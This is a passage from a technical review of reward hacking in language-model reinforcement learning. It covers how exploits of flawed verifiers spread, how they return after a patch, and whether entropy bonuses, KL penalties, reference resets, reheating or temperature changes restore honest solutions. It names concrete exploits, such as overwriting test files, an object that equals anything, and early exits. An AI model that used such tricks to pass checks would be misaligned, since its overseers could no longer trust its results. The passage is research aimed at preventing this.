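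If the failures are empty functions or code that doesn't compile, pushing the model toward them doesn't help it solve the task. Malformed responses earn 0 in Li and colleagues' set-up, well above −2.5, so the penalty can reinforce them when a group contains nothing better. Useless but unpenalized responses did take over in Wong and colleagues' collapsed runs. Before using a strong penalty on a converged model, developers could read a sample of its failures to see what the penalty would reinforce.

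The Countdown-Code runs also show that a method can remove an exploit but teach the task less well. One alternative audited single responses at random and penalized caught exploits more heavily to make up for the ones it missed. It brought the late exploit rate below 1% in all three seeds with about as many audits as the method that started with the fewest passes, but its models' accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower.

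Most of that gap probably came from randomness in the updates. A second alternative also corrected for missed exploits on average, but it adjusted the advantages of whole groups and lost 8.0 to 11.5 points. Auditing every passing response, which this method imitates on average, came within about two points of the best method. The exploit rate alone would not have revealed these losses.

### What replaces the exploit

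A policy that can no longer use one exploit may switch to another. Beigi and colleagues tested this by closing two of their three loopholes and continuing training from the checkpoint at step 180. After 60 more steps, 61% of rollouts exploited the remaining loophole when it was the object that equals anything, 54% when it was the configuration file, and 49% when it was the early exit. In each case, the total exploit rate was higher than the 40% measured when the loopholes were closed. It would probably have risen without the patch too, since the original run levelled off near 65%.

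In the rule-making simulations of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, scores in most environments peaked early, but the number of discovered loopholes kept growing as long as patching continued.

A model can also replace an exploit with wrong answers. Xu's reward gives 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format. The penalty subtracts 1 from a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled, so that answer earns 0. Accuracy was 82% without the penalty, 61% with a constant penalty applied from the start of training, and 55% when that penalty was doubled. Xu interprets the drop as the loss of accuracy that the shortcut had inflated. But the reward also gave the model a small incentive to answer wrongly whenever its answer did not depend on the order of the frames, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

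Even when honest solutions replace the exploit, the model may return to it quickly. After training their model for 80 steps on the complete test suite, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy back to the flawed verifier. Exploits rose from 3% of rollouts to 25%, the researchers' threshold for sustained exploitation, in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

The researchers connect this with the model's continued ability to explain exploits. They showed it a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the verifier would accept it, and why. The model answered all three questions well for about 74% of the exploits before the switch to the true tests and about 73% afterward, even though it had almost stopped exploiting by then.

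The remaining 3% may be enough to explain the fast return. A behaviour in 3% of rollouts appears at least once in about 39% of groups of 16, so training can amplify it immediately, whereas in the original run the exploits first had to emerge. Whatever the cause, one unpatched environment in a later training run could restore an exploit that had seemed gone.

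## Entropy bonuses and KL penalties as safeguards

Correcting the reward worked best in runs that still contained many honest attempts. Developers can try to preserve those attempts by adding a KL penalty to the training objective, or an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Both terms are easy to add at any point in a run, but after an exploit has taken over, far fewer honest attempts remain to preserve.

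### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy lost and 76% of the performance gained. One curve fitted the results closely:

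*R* = −*a* · exp(*H*) + *b*

*R* is accuracy on held-out problems, *H* is policy entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The curve reaches its maximum, *b* − *a*, when entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward. Under a flawed verifier, a model could lose its entropy while gaining reward from an exploit, and that entropy would already be gone when the verifier was later patched.

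The curve describes training runs in which nobody controls entropy. With such control, a model can improve without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting entropy. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and passed that of the model trained without the bonus.

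Cui and colleagues also derive how much entropy changes in one small update. At a single token position:

Δ*H* ≈ −Cov(log *π*(*v*), Δ*z*(*v*))

Here *π*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, Δ*z*(*v*) is the change in its logit, and the covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the policy. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%. An update that widens the gap between their logits by 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.9 × 0.1 × ln 9 × 0.1, or about 0.02, and entropy falls from 0.33 to about 0.31. Narrowing the gap by 0.1 raises entropy by about the same amount. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the formula on real training runs, where it correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases.

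Since the change in a logit depends on the advantage, entropy falls when training rewards tokens that were already likely. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that models assign higher probabilities to responses with positive advantages. Updates on likely responses change entropy more, so positive advantages affect entropy more than negative ones do, even though GRPO's advantages average zero within each group.

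Once an exploit begins to spread, it is both likely and rewarded, so reinforcing it lowers entropy quickly. Patching the exploit reverses this in any group whose samples still receive different rewards. Training then makes the likely exploit less likely and rare correct programs more likely, and both changes raise entropy. Entropy should therefore rise for a while in a run that is recovering.

### What the two terms add after a collapse

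The two-response example, in which the model writes a correct program with probability *q* and the exploit otherwise, shows how large each term's push would be. The figures below are calculations from that example, and no published run has measured them. After the patch, the reward gradient on the correct program's logit is *q*(1 − *q*). An entropy bonus with coefficient *β* adds:

*βq*(1 − *q*) · ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)

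The logarithm grows slowly as *q* shrinks. At *q* = 0.0001 it is 9.21, so a bonus with *β* = 0.01 adds about 9% to the reward gradient and reduces the escape time from about 5,000 units to about 4,600.

The usual KL penalty, *β* · KL(policy‖reference), contributes a very similar expression. If the reference model writes a correct program with probability *q*ᵣ, the penalty adds:

*βq*(1 − *q*) · [ln(*q*ᵣ/(1 − *q*ᵣ)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))]

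The table uses *β* = 0.01 for both terms and a reference model that is correct 20% of the time. The percentages compare each term with the reward gradient.

| *q* | Reward gradient | Added by entropy bonus | Added by KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0020 (2.2%) | 0.0007 (0.8%) |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00045 (4.6%) | 0.00032 (3.2%) |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.000069 (6.9%) | 0.000055 (5.5%) |
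| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000092 (9.2%) | 0.0000078 (7.8%) |

The gradients of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty both contain the factor *q*(1 − *q*), so they shrink along with the reward gradient they are meant to support. The bonus's gradient is about 215 times larger at *q* = 0.1 than at *q* = 0.0001. Either term is therefore far more effective if developers add it before the collapse.

The entropy bonus helps even less under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplies the effect of a rare success by 3.75 in groups of 16 but leaves the bonus unchanged, so the extra 9% from the bonus falls to about 2.5%.

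The entropy bonus has one advantage over the reward. The trainer can compute it from the model's full next-token distribution, so it still produces a small gradient when all 16 programs in a group are exploits. If almost nothing else produces a gradient, the Adam optimizer may enlarge this one considerably. But the bonus raises the probability of every unlikely token, and a language model has tens of thousands of them. If the token that opens a correct program is one of 100 equally unlikely tokens, the bonus raises all 100 equally.

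Adding a term early does not guarantee protection either. Suppose the unpatched exploit always earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. Training reduces honest attempts until the bonus balances the difference in reward, when the ratio of honest attempts to exploits is exp(−0.5/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, honest attempts level off at 0.7% of responses. With *β* = 0.01, they level off below one in 10²¹, so the bonus gives no practical protection in a long enough run. A KL penalty preserves more honest attempts if the reference model is honest. With a reference that attempts the task 90% of the time and *β* = 0.1, honest attempts level off at 5.7%.

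Swapping the two models in the KL penalty changes how it behaves after a collapse. KL(reference‖policy) is a form of distillation, because it trains the policy on what the reference model would write. Its gradient, *q*ᵣ − *q*, therefore stays near 0.2 however small *q* becomes.

### A search agent that collapsed and then overshot

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed account of trying one entropy control after another. Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The training involved no exploit or patch, so it is evidence only about whether developers can control entropy once they decide to.

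| Version | Entropy control | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| v2 | Entropy bonus | Entropy rose until the output was incoherent |
| v3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Still unstable |
| v4 | Clip-Higher | Entropy collapsed later |
| v5 | Clip-Cov, with Clip-Higher | Entropy settled near 0.73, then drifted to about 0.64 |

Nothing crashed in v1, and the reward could look flat but acceptable while the rollouts in each group became more alike and their advantages shrank. The entropy bonus in v2 overcorrected. Verma's summaries of v3 disagree about whether the collapse returned or the explosion happened again more slowly.

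Verma's explanation is that a bonus applies a constant force while the pressure towards collapse varies during training. The two-response example is consistent with this. Its balance point, exp(−0.5/*β*), rises from almost zero to 0.7% when *β* increases tenfold, so a small error in the coefficient has a large effect. Once every rollout in a group earns the same reward, nothing opposes the bonus, which keeps pushing the policy towards uniformly random tokens.

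Clip-Higher raises the upper limit in GRPO's clipping, so the probability of a rare token with a positive advantage can grow faster. This gave v4 more time but did not remove the pressure on likely tokens.

Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues devised, acts on those likely tokens. It computes each token's contribution to the covariance between probability and advantage, then leaves a small share of the tokens with high values out of the update. In v5 the share was two in 10,000. Verma reports that entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts, then stayed in a usable range through step 750.

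The band is about four times v1's starting entropy, so v5 did not simply preserve the original level. Verma logged only some points on the entropy curves and interpolated the rest, so the swings are less certain than the endpoints. In one summary, v5 also has a redesigned reward, which may partly explain its success.

Accuracy is harder to judge. Between steps 500 and 750, v5 gained 8.4 points on one question set and 5.6 on another, but each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three and two more correct answers. A TriviaQA score of 66.7% fell to 55.6% and 44.0% in two re-tests on 500 questions. Verma considers only v5's ranking above the earlier versions to be supported.

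A companion project more closely resembles training after an exploit has been patched. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software repositories, with reward only for passing the tests. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the responses shrank to about four tokens. Adding Clip-Cov and a KL penalty kept the next run from collapsing. By the sixth version, training was stable to step 146 but the model was not learning, which Verma attributes to tasks that were too hard for it. Entropy control kept the responses varied but could not produce the successes that training needed. A patched run with a very low *q* could end up in the same state.

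### Steering entropy to a target

The failure of Verma's bonuses is consistent with a controlled comparison in *SCOPE-RL* (2025). Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several bonus strengths and clipping limits and averaged its scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.60 |
| Entropy bonus, *β* = 0.01 | 51.71 |
| Entropy bonus, *β* = 0.03 | 51.10 |
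| Entropy bonus, *β* = 0.05 | 47.23 |
| Clip-Higher, upper limit 0.4 | 47.25 |
| Clip-Higher, upper limit 0.5 | 46.66 |
| SCOPE-RL, target entropy 0.5 | 54.84 |

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties could both raise entropy, but the reward often dropped when they did. An entropy bonus of 0.05 lowered the reward by more than four points. In the two-response example, the bonus would need a coefficient of about 0.11 to double the plain reward gradient at *q* = 0.0001, or about 0.4 under GRPO's normalization. A bonus strong enough to reverse the collapse would probably badly degrade the rest of the model's behaviour first.

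SCOPE-RL, the method that did best, compares entropy with a target at every step. When entropy is too low, it adds a few correct responses sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and when entropy is too high, it uses a lower temperature. These additions make up less than 2% of the samples. A target of 0.5 gave a higher average than 0.25, 0.75 or 1.00, but all four beat GRPO.

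SCOPE-RL also preserved the model's ability to find rare solutions. Wang and colleagues gave three versions of Qwen2.5-7B 1,024 tries at each AIME 2024 problem. The untrained model solved 80.0% of the problems at least once, the GRPO model 73.3% and the SCOPE-RL model 86.7%. For a patched run, this measure matters more than single-try accuracy because training can reinforce a solution that appears only once in 1,000 tries.

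However, SCOPE-RL counts any response that passes the verifier as correct. If the verifier is flawed, the added responses would often be exploits, and the model might learn more varied ways to cheat. Once the verifier is patched, a model that had fully converged on the exploit would produce no passing responses to add, so the control would have no effect.

A simpler control adjusts the entropy bonus automatically. In the experiment that held entropy near its starting level, Jin and colleagues applied the bonus only when entropy was below a target. They raised the bonus coefficient by a fixed amount after each step with entropy below the target and lowered it after each step with entropy above it. Entropy still fell sharply at first, then rose again and fluctuated around the target. An exploit that spreads in the first few dozen steps might take over before such a controller restores entropy.

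Entrocraft, the method in the 2026 paper by Li and colleagues on entropy curves, controls entropy by choosing which rollouts to use in each update. It leaves the reward and the objective unchanged. The developer specifies an entropy range for each step. If entropy is within the range, Entrocraft uses every rollout. If entropy is below the range, it discards rollouts with positive advantages, which tend to lower entropy further. If entropy is above the range, it discards those with negative advantages.

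If four rollouts in a group of 16 pass and 12 fail, the update uses only the 12 failures when entropy is too low. Training makes those failures less likely and spreads their probability to other responses. Once entropy returns to the target range, the update includes the passing rollouts again.

Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. All the methods in the table build on GRPO, and the scores are averages over three benchmarks with 32 answers per question.

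| Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.0 | 71.9 |
| Clip-Higher | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2 | 71.7 |
| Entrocraft | 53.5 | 78.2 |

The best schedule lowered the target entropy range linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2. A fixed target of 0.5 worked at first but became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. By then the model solved most problems, which left only a few failed rollouts for each attempt to raise entropy. In a longer comparison, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 9.9% after 100,000 samples to 9.4% after 400,000, while Entrocraft's rose from 13.1% to 16.2%.

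Clip-Cov's results vary more between studies. In Entrocraft's long comparison, it did well up to 300,000 samples, then lost ground when entropy exploded. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, reports larger gains on Qwen2.5-32B, where Clip-Cov averaged 50.3 and GRPO averaged 45.8. KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance, reached 52.2.

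None of these tests involved an exploit. With a flawed verifier, Entrocraft would probably slow an exploit's spread, because it stops reinforcing passing responses whenever entropy drops too low, but it would hold back correct programs just as much.

The same rule could do harm after a patch. Suppose a group contains one correct program and 15 exploits, and entropy is below the range. The correct program has a positive advantage, so Entrocraft discards it and trains only on the exploits, which have negative advantages. Penalizing a response hardly changes a softmax policy that is almost certain to give it. In the two-response example at *q* = 0.0001, discarding the correct program weakens that group's push towards correct programs by a factor of more than 9,000. A developer who uses this kind of filter after a patch should exempt responses that the patched verifier accepts.

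### High entropy with a settled choice

All of these controls track average token entropy, which may barely change with the model's choice between cheating and doing the task. Suppose one token in a 500-token response decides whether the model overwrites the tests or starts a real solution, and the other 499 have an average entropy of 0.3. If the model picks each option half the time, the average over the response is 0.3008. If it picks the real solution once in 10,000 times, the average is 0.2994. The average is therefore nearly the same whether the model cheats half the time or almost always.

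An entropy bonus can also raise average entropy without changing the choice to use the exploit. Its gradient is about 215 times larger at a token with a 90–10 split than at one where the alternative has a probability of 0.0001. Most of the added entropy would go into wording that was still unsettled, and the average would reach the controller's target.

Yu and colleagues give this objection a formal basis. They separate the entropy of complete responses into several parts, including uncertainty about whether a response will pass, variety among strategies and variety in how the model writes out one strategy. For valid solutions to a problem, the last two parts add up exactly:

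*H*(response) = *H*(strategy) + average *H*(response given strategy)

Their measure of variety in strategies is exp(*H*(strategy)), the effective number of strategies. For the choice between the exploit and a correct program, it is 2 when the split is even and 1.001 at *q* = 0.0001, however many ways the model can phrase the exploit.

The experiments compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ranking the methods by average token entropy did not match ranking them by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the problems in MATH500. In all 12 final models, failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones, so a high average can partly reflect confusion in responses that receive no reward.

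The number of distinct valid strategies correlated more closely with repeated-sampling success. Models that kept more of their original strategies tended to solve more MATH500 problems at least once in 64 tries, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six 3B models and 1.00 across five 7B models. Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory because there were so few models and each was trained only once. They studied only mathematics, and none of their models learned an exploit.

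One run of a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov shows what can happen when rewards stop varying. Its MATH500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its responses ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout failed, so in most updates the rewards were all the same and Clip-Cov had no tokens to restrain. This model had not converged on an exploit, but if every rollout in a group kept using an exploit after it was patched, they would all get the same reward and Clip-Cov would have just as little to act on.

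Developers therefore need to measure directly which behaviour the model chooses. They can label a sample of rollouts as exploits, correct responses and honest failures, and estimate *q* by drawing many responses to the same prompts under the patched verifier. Simple counts of behaviour can give an earlier warning than the reward. In a later series of failed search-agent runs, Verma saw the number of search turns per question become erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell.

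### Resetting the reference model

A KL penalty limits learning as well as reward hacking, so some developers periodically reset the reference model to the current model. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, used such resets. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, so the model can then move further from the original reference.

If the model has been learning an exploit, each reset makes that behavior part of the reference, so the penalty no longer counts it as a deviation. In the earlier case, where the exploit always paid and honest attempts succeeded half the time, an honest reference with *β* = 0.1 kept honest attempts at 5.7% of responses. If that model becomes the new reference and training continues until the reward and penalty balance again, honest attempts fall to 0.04%, because the penalty, at the same strength, now keeps the model close to a reference that mostly cheats.

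The new reference can also limit how far the model recovers after a patch. If a correct program earns a reward of 1 and the exploit earns 0, training in the two-response example settles where the log-odds of a correct program are 1/*β* higher than the reference's. The table compares the original reference, which is correct 20% of the time, with one reset at *q* = 0.0001.

| KL coefficient | Final *q*, original reference | Final *q*, reset reference |
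|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.5% |

Resetting the reference policy hardly affects where training ends when the KL coefficient is small, although the original reference would have slightly helped recovery and the new one does not. If the coefficient is large, a reset at the wrong time can almost prevent recovery.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues nevertheless find that resets can reduce reward hacking (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change would lose the high score. For example, a judge model might reward a wrong answer only when it has one specific format. Flatter regions tend to have more accurate rewards, and resets steer training towards them. In their experiments on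 summarizing text with a learned reward model, resets led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards.

They then penalize sharpness directly by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective. This gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty in their tests, which included mathematics with rule-based rewards and with a language model as judge. In one run with a judge, the gradient grew just as the model began to fool the judge and true accuracy collapsed, and regularization prevented both the fooling and the collapse.

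These results concern training before the model converges on an exploit, and they depend on the exploit being fragile. Overwriting a test file works on any problem and with any printed message, so this exploit occupies a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues say they have not shown that their method avoids regions that are flat but wrong.

Gradient regularization would not help a converged model leave such a region either. After a patch, the gradient in the two-response example is close to zero at the exploit and largest at *q* = 0.5, so a penalty on its size slightly favors staying at the exploit. A developer who uses resets can avoid the worst case by checking the current model's exploit rate before making it the reference, and by keeping the earlier reference in case an exploit turns up later.

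## Making a collapsed policy explore again

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties push only weakly towards a correct response that has become very rare. Reheating is a separate phase that raises a collapsed policy's entropy before reinforcement learning resumes. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, reheated models by training them to match more random versions of themselves. Those models had collapsed while learning mathematics without learning an exploit, so the results show whether reheating restores exploration, but we can only infer whether it would help a policy that has converged on an exploit.

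### Matching a higher-temperature copy

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. The sampler divides every logit by the temperature *T* before it applies the softmax function, so a temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together:

*π*_T(*v*) ∝ *π*(*v*)^(1/*T*)

Raising the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. In the two-response example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so a *q* of 0.0001 becomes 0.0099. At 1.2, the temperature that Yang and colleagues chose, it becomes 0.00046.

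Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model with DAPO, the variant of GRPO used in the arithmetic experiments, until entropy has settled at a low level. The chosen checkpoints had a mean token entropy below 0.08.
2. Sample responses from this model at the normal temperature of 1.
3. At each token position in those responses, divide the model's logits by 1.2 and apply softmax. The result is a target distribution, which stays fixed during the update.
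4. Update the weights to reduce KL(target‖policy), computed over the whole vocabulary.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, building each target from the updated model. Stop once entropy has jumped above 0.12, while accuracy is still stable.
6. Resume DAPO at the normal temperature.

Steps 2 to 5 use no reward, so the model can reheat without sampling a single correct response.

### A gradient that does not depend on sampling a success

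Let *p* be the target's probability of the correct program. With two responses, the divergence in step 4 is:

KL(target‖policy) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Since the target is fixed, the model can only change ln *q* and ln(1 − *q*). Raising the correct program's logit increases ln *q* at the rate 1 − *q* and lowers ln(1 − *q*) at the rate *q*. The divergence therefore falls at the rate:

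*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*

The gradient of KL(target‖policy) has no factor of *q*, unlike the reward gradient, *q*(1 − *q*). This KL averages over the target instead of the policy, so the correct program counts with weight *p*, however rarely the policy writes it. If the target keeps that program at 1%, the gradient's magnitude stays close to 0.01 as *q* approaches zero. Supervised training on a correct program is the case where *p* = 1, which explains why the supervised phase in Razin and colleagues' experiments worked where rewards had failed.

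Yang and colleagues rebuild the target from the model at every update, so *p* shrinks as *q* does, roughly in proportion to *q*^(1/*T*). The push still fades, but more slowly than the reward gradient. The table gives its size in the two-response example. Like the other figures from that example, these are calculated, and no published run has measured them.

| *q* | Reward gradient | Reheating at *T* = 1.2 | Reheating at *T* = 2 |
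|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 0.030 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00036 | 0.0098 |

At the same learning rate, the plain reward gradient takes about 4,950 units of time to raise *q* from 0.0001 to 0.01. Reheating takes about 95 units at a temperature of 2 and 1,700 at 1.2. GRPO with groups of 16 takes about 1,320, so reheating at 1.2 is no faster on average. But GRPO's average includes long stretches without a success, whereas reheating raises *q* at every update.

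In the experiments, however, targets at temperatures of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 produced almost the same rise in entropy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the targets' gradients being nearly parallel in a collapsed model. An optimizer such as Adam could then cancel most of the difference in their magnitude.

They also tried the reverse divergence, KL(policy‖target), and proved that reducing it is locally the same as raising entropy, with the gradient scaled by 1 − 1/*T*, so the gradient fades as an entropy bonus's does. At *q* = 0.0001 and a temperature of 2, it is only about a twentieth as large as the gradient of KL(target‖policy). In practice, both restored entropy to a similar level, but KL(target‖policy) gave better average scores after further reinforcement learning.

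### Results on mathematics and code

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. They then compared reheating with continued DAPO, with two methods that preserve entropy during training, and with two that change only the sampling temperature. The table shows averages across five mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per question.

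| Method | 4B, accuracy | 4B, solved at least once | 8B, accuracy | 8B, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 29.40 | 43.27 | 34.27 | 51.60 |
| Entropy bonus | 29.94 | 43.95 | 35.44 | 49.79 |
| Advantages adjusted for entropy | 30.69 | 45.14 | 34.31 | 48.87 |
| Sampling temperature raised to 1.2 | 30.86 | 44.70 | 35.93 | 52.66 |
| Adaptive sampling temperature | 29.73 | 44.11 | 34.71 | 49.89 |
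| Reheating, KL(policy‖target) | 30.98 | 45.41 | 36.02 | 50.12 |
| Reheating, KL(target‖policy) | 31.46 | 46.05 | 36.60 | 54.74 |

Reheating with KL(target‖policy) scored highest in every column. It beat plain DAPO by about two points of accuracy, but it beat raising the sampling temperature by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the results have no error bars. On the larger model, it also increased the share of questions solved at least once by 2.1 points more than the higher temperature did, but three extra AIME questions account for nearly all of that difference.

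The collapsed models were already competent, with the 4B model solving 86.1% of MATH-500 problems per try. Reheating did not reduce accuracy on that benchmark or on a set of science questions. In a smaller model studied more closely, reheating hardly changed which ten tokens were most likely at each position. It seems to have given more probability to alternatives that were already among the model's most likely tokens.

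Entropy rose slowly at first, then jumped after about nine or ten updates. Yang and colleagues suggest that some unlikely lines of reasoning had become common enough to be sampled, which led the model into contexts it had not been reaching. Sampled responses also diverged from the model's most likely response earlier, after about 49 tokens instead of 57.

Entropy does not stop rising by itself. In a longer run, it began rising sharply after about 16 updates and reached 2.5 by update 31. The procedure raised entropy from 0.8 to over 7 within 17 updates when applied to a model before any reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have to monitor accuracy and entropy throughout. The procedure takes 15% to 17% as long as the full reinforcement learning run.

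Two further tests more closely resemble a stuck coding run. In the first, with only 2,048 training problems, entropy under DAPO fell below 0.04, and around step 200 the gradients began to spike and the reward declined. A reheated run had neither the spikes nor the decline. In the second, reheating after training on competitive programming raised entropy from 0.051 to 0.127, but accuracy on HumanEval increased only from 83.5% to 84.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that code may contain fewer points where a different token leads to a different solution.

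### Raising only the sampling temperature

A developer can leave the weights unchanged and sample training rollouts at a higher temperature. At *q* = 0.0001, a temperature of 2 would increase the share of 16-rollout groups with a correct program from 0.16% to about 15%. A temperature of 1.2 would increase it to 0.74%.

Those figures treat a response as a single choice, but in a real program, the extra randomness affects every token. Suppose an honest attempt begins with a token that has a probability of 0.0001, then needs 500 more tokens, each with a 99.9% chance of being right. Once begun, an attempt succeeds 61% of the time at the normal temperature, 21% of the time at 1.2, and about once in six million tries at 2. Raising the temperature to 1.2 makes the model start honest attempts 4.6 times as often, but correct responses become only 1.6 times as common. No other temperature does noticeably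 better in this example.

Reheating may partly avoid this drawback because it trains on responses that the model samples. If nearly all of those are exploits, the updates mainly make the model's choices while cheating more random, including the choice to cheat. The probabilities of later tokens in an honest attempt would change only because they depend on the same weights.

A fixed sampling temperature also loses its effect as training continues, because training that keeps reinforcing the most likely response can offset the higher temperature by widening the gaps between logits. At a temperature of 1.2, logits that are 20% further apart give the same probabilities as the original logits at a temperature of 1. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states that a higher temperature only delays entropy collapse, but does so in its review of earlier methods and cites no experiment for it.

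Their theory does describe a feedback loop that would produce this result. As training concentrates the policy, the rare tokens that could spread it out again appear in fewer samples. In their GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at the normal temperature, entropy approached zero by about step 1,000, and accuracy stopped improving around the same time.

STARE counters the loop by multiplying the advantages of the rarest 10% of tokens in successful responses by 1.1 whenever entropy is below 0.3. After 4,000 steps, a model trained with STARE reached 44.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 37.1% for one trained with an improved version of GRPO. After the exploit is patched, however, a group in which every response attempts it has no positive advantages to multiply.

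### Temperature spikes on an arithmetic puzzle

In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a student project report from a Stanford course, Gupta tested short increases in temperature on a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and the task contained no exploit. Gupta trained it for 100 steps with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group.

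In the baseline run, which had no temperature spikes, responses became more alike. The share of distinct answer structures within a group fell from 0.87 to 0.59, and token entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.26. But the share of groups with zero advantages stayed near 28%. At the start, almost all of these groups had only wrong but correctly formatted answers, and by the end, most had only correct answers. The model still got a useful gradient from the other 72%, so falling diversity had not stopped it from learning.

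Gupta then tried two ways of raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 and letting it decay. In the first, the temperature rose when the training set expanded from three-number problems to all problems. In the second, it rose whenever too many responses ended without an answer, which happened so often that the temperature stayed near 1.2. Accuracy on a single try fell from 56.3% to 50.8% and 51.1%, respectively. Neither method showed any sign of a benefit, but the evidence of harm is weak because Gupta ran each method only once and two baseline runs had suggested a margin of error of about five points.

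The model never solved 11 of the 50 test problems in 320 attempts at each, and all 11 required multiplication or division. In one, the goal was to make 44 from 2, 4 and 26, which is possible only as 2 × (26 − 4) or a reordering of it. In 89 readable attempts, the model never multiplied or divided. Gupta sampled these at a temperature of 0.6 and allowed only the 20 most likely tokens, so multiplication may have had some small probability. Even so, a modest increase in temperature is unlikely to lead the model to the solution.

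Fine-tuning on the model's own successes did not help either, even when Gupta kept only those that used multiplication or division. The model used these operations a little more often but still solved none of the 11 problems.

### Bringing in signal from outside the policy

Correct examples can teach a behaviour that the model never samples, but developers may not have any for the problems it is stuck on. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) instead uses a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a response. These scores can show which of several failed attempts came closest to a solution.

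VeriGate uses these scores only when every response in a group receives zero reward from the verifier, and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. Groups in which every response fails are common even without an exploit. On the MATH training problems, all of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's sampled responses failed for 45.6% of prompts before training and 39.9% after one epoch of GRPO.

When the group gives no signal, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

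*c*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*_S

*S* is the number of steps in the response. The method then subtracts the mean of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation. The following made-up group has two failed responses of three steps each.

| Response | Step scores | Sum from each step onward | Advantage of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 | +1.70, +0.27, −1.01 |
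| B | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.74, −0.69, −1.01 |

Training would reinforce the good second step in response A and discourage the poor one in B, although both final answers were wrong. The sums also favour early steps because more scores follow them. A response padded with acceptable steps could gain credit in the same way.

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative improvements of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. One benchmark, AMC, accounted for over two thirds of the smaller model's gain.

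Replacing the verifier with the process model's scores in every group reduced the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 14.2%, compared with 39.8% under GRPO. When the researchers combined the step scores into one score per response and used it only in groups where every response failed, accuracy was 39.6%. Using the verifier's scores wherever they differed between responses apparently prevented most of the damage.

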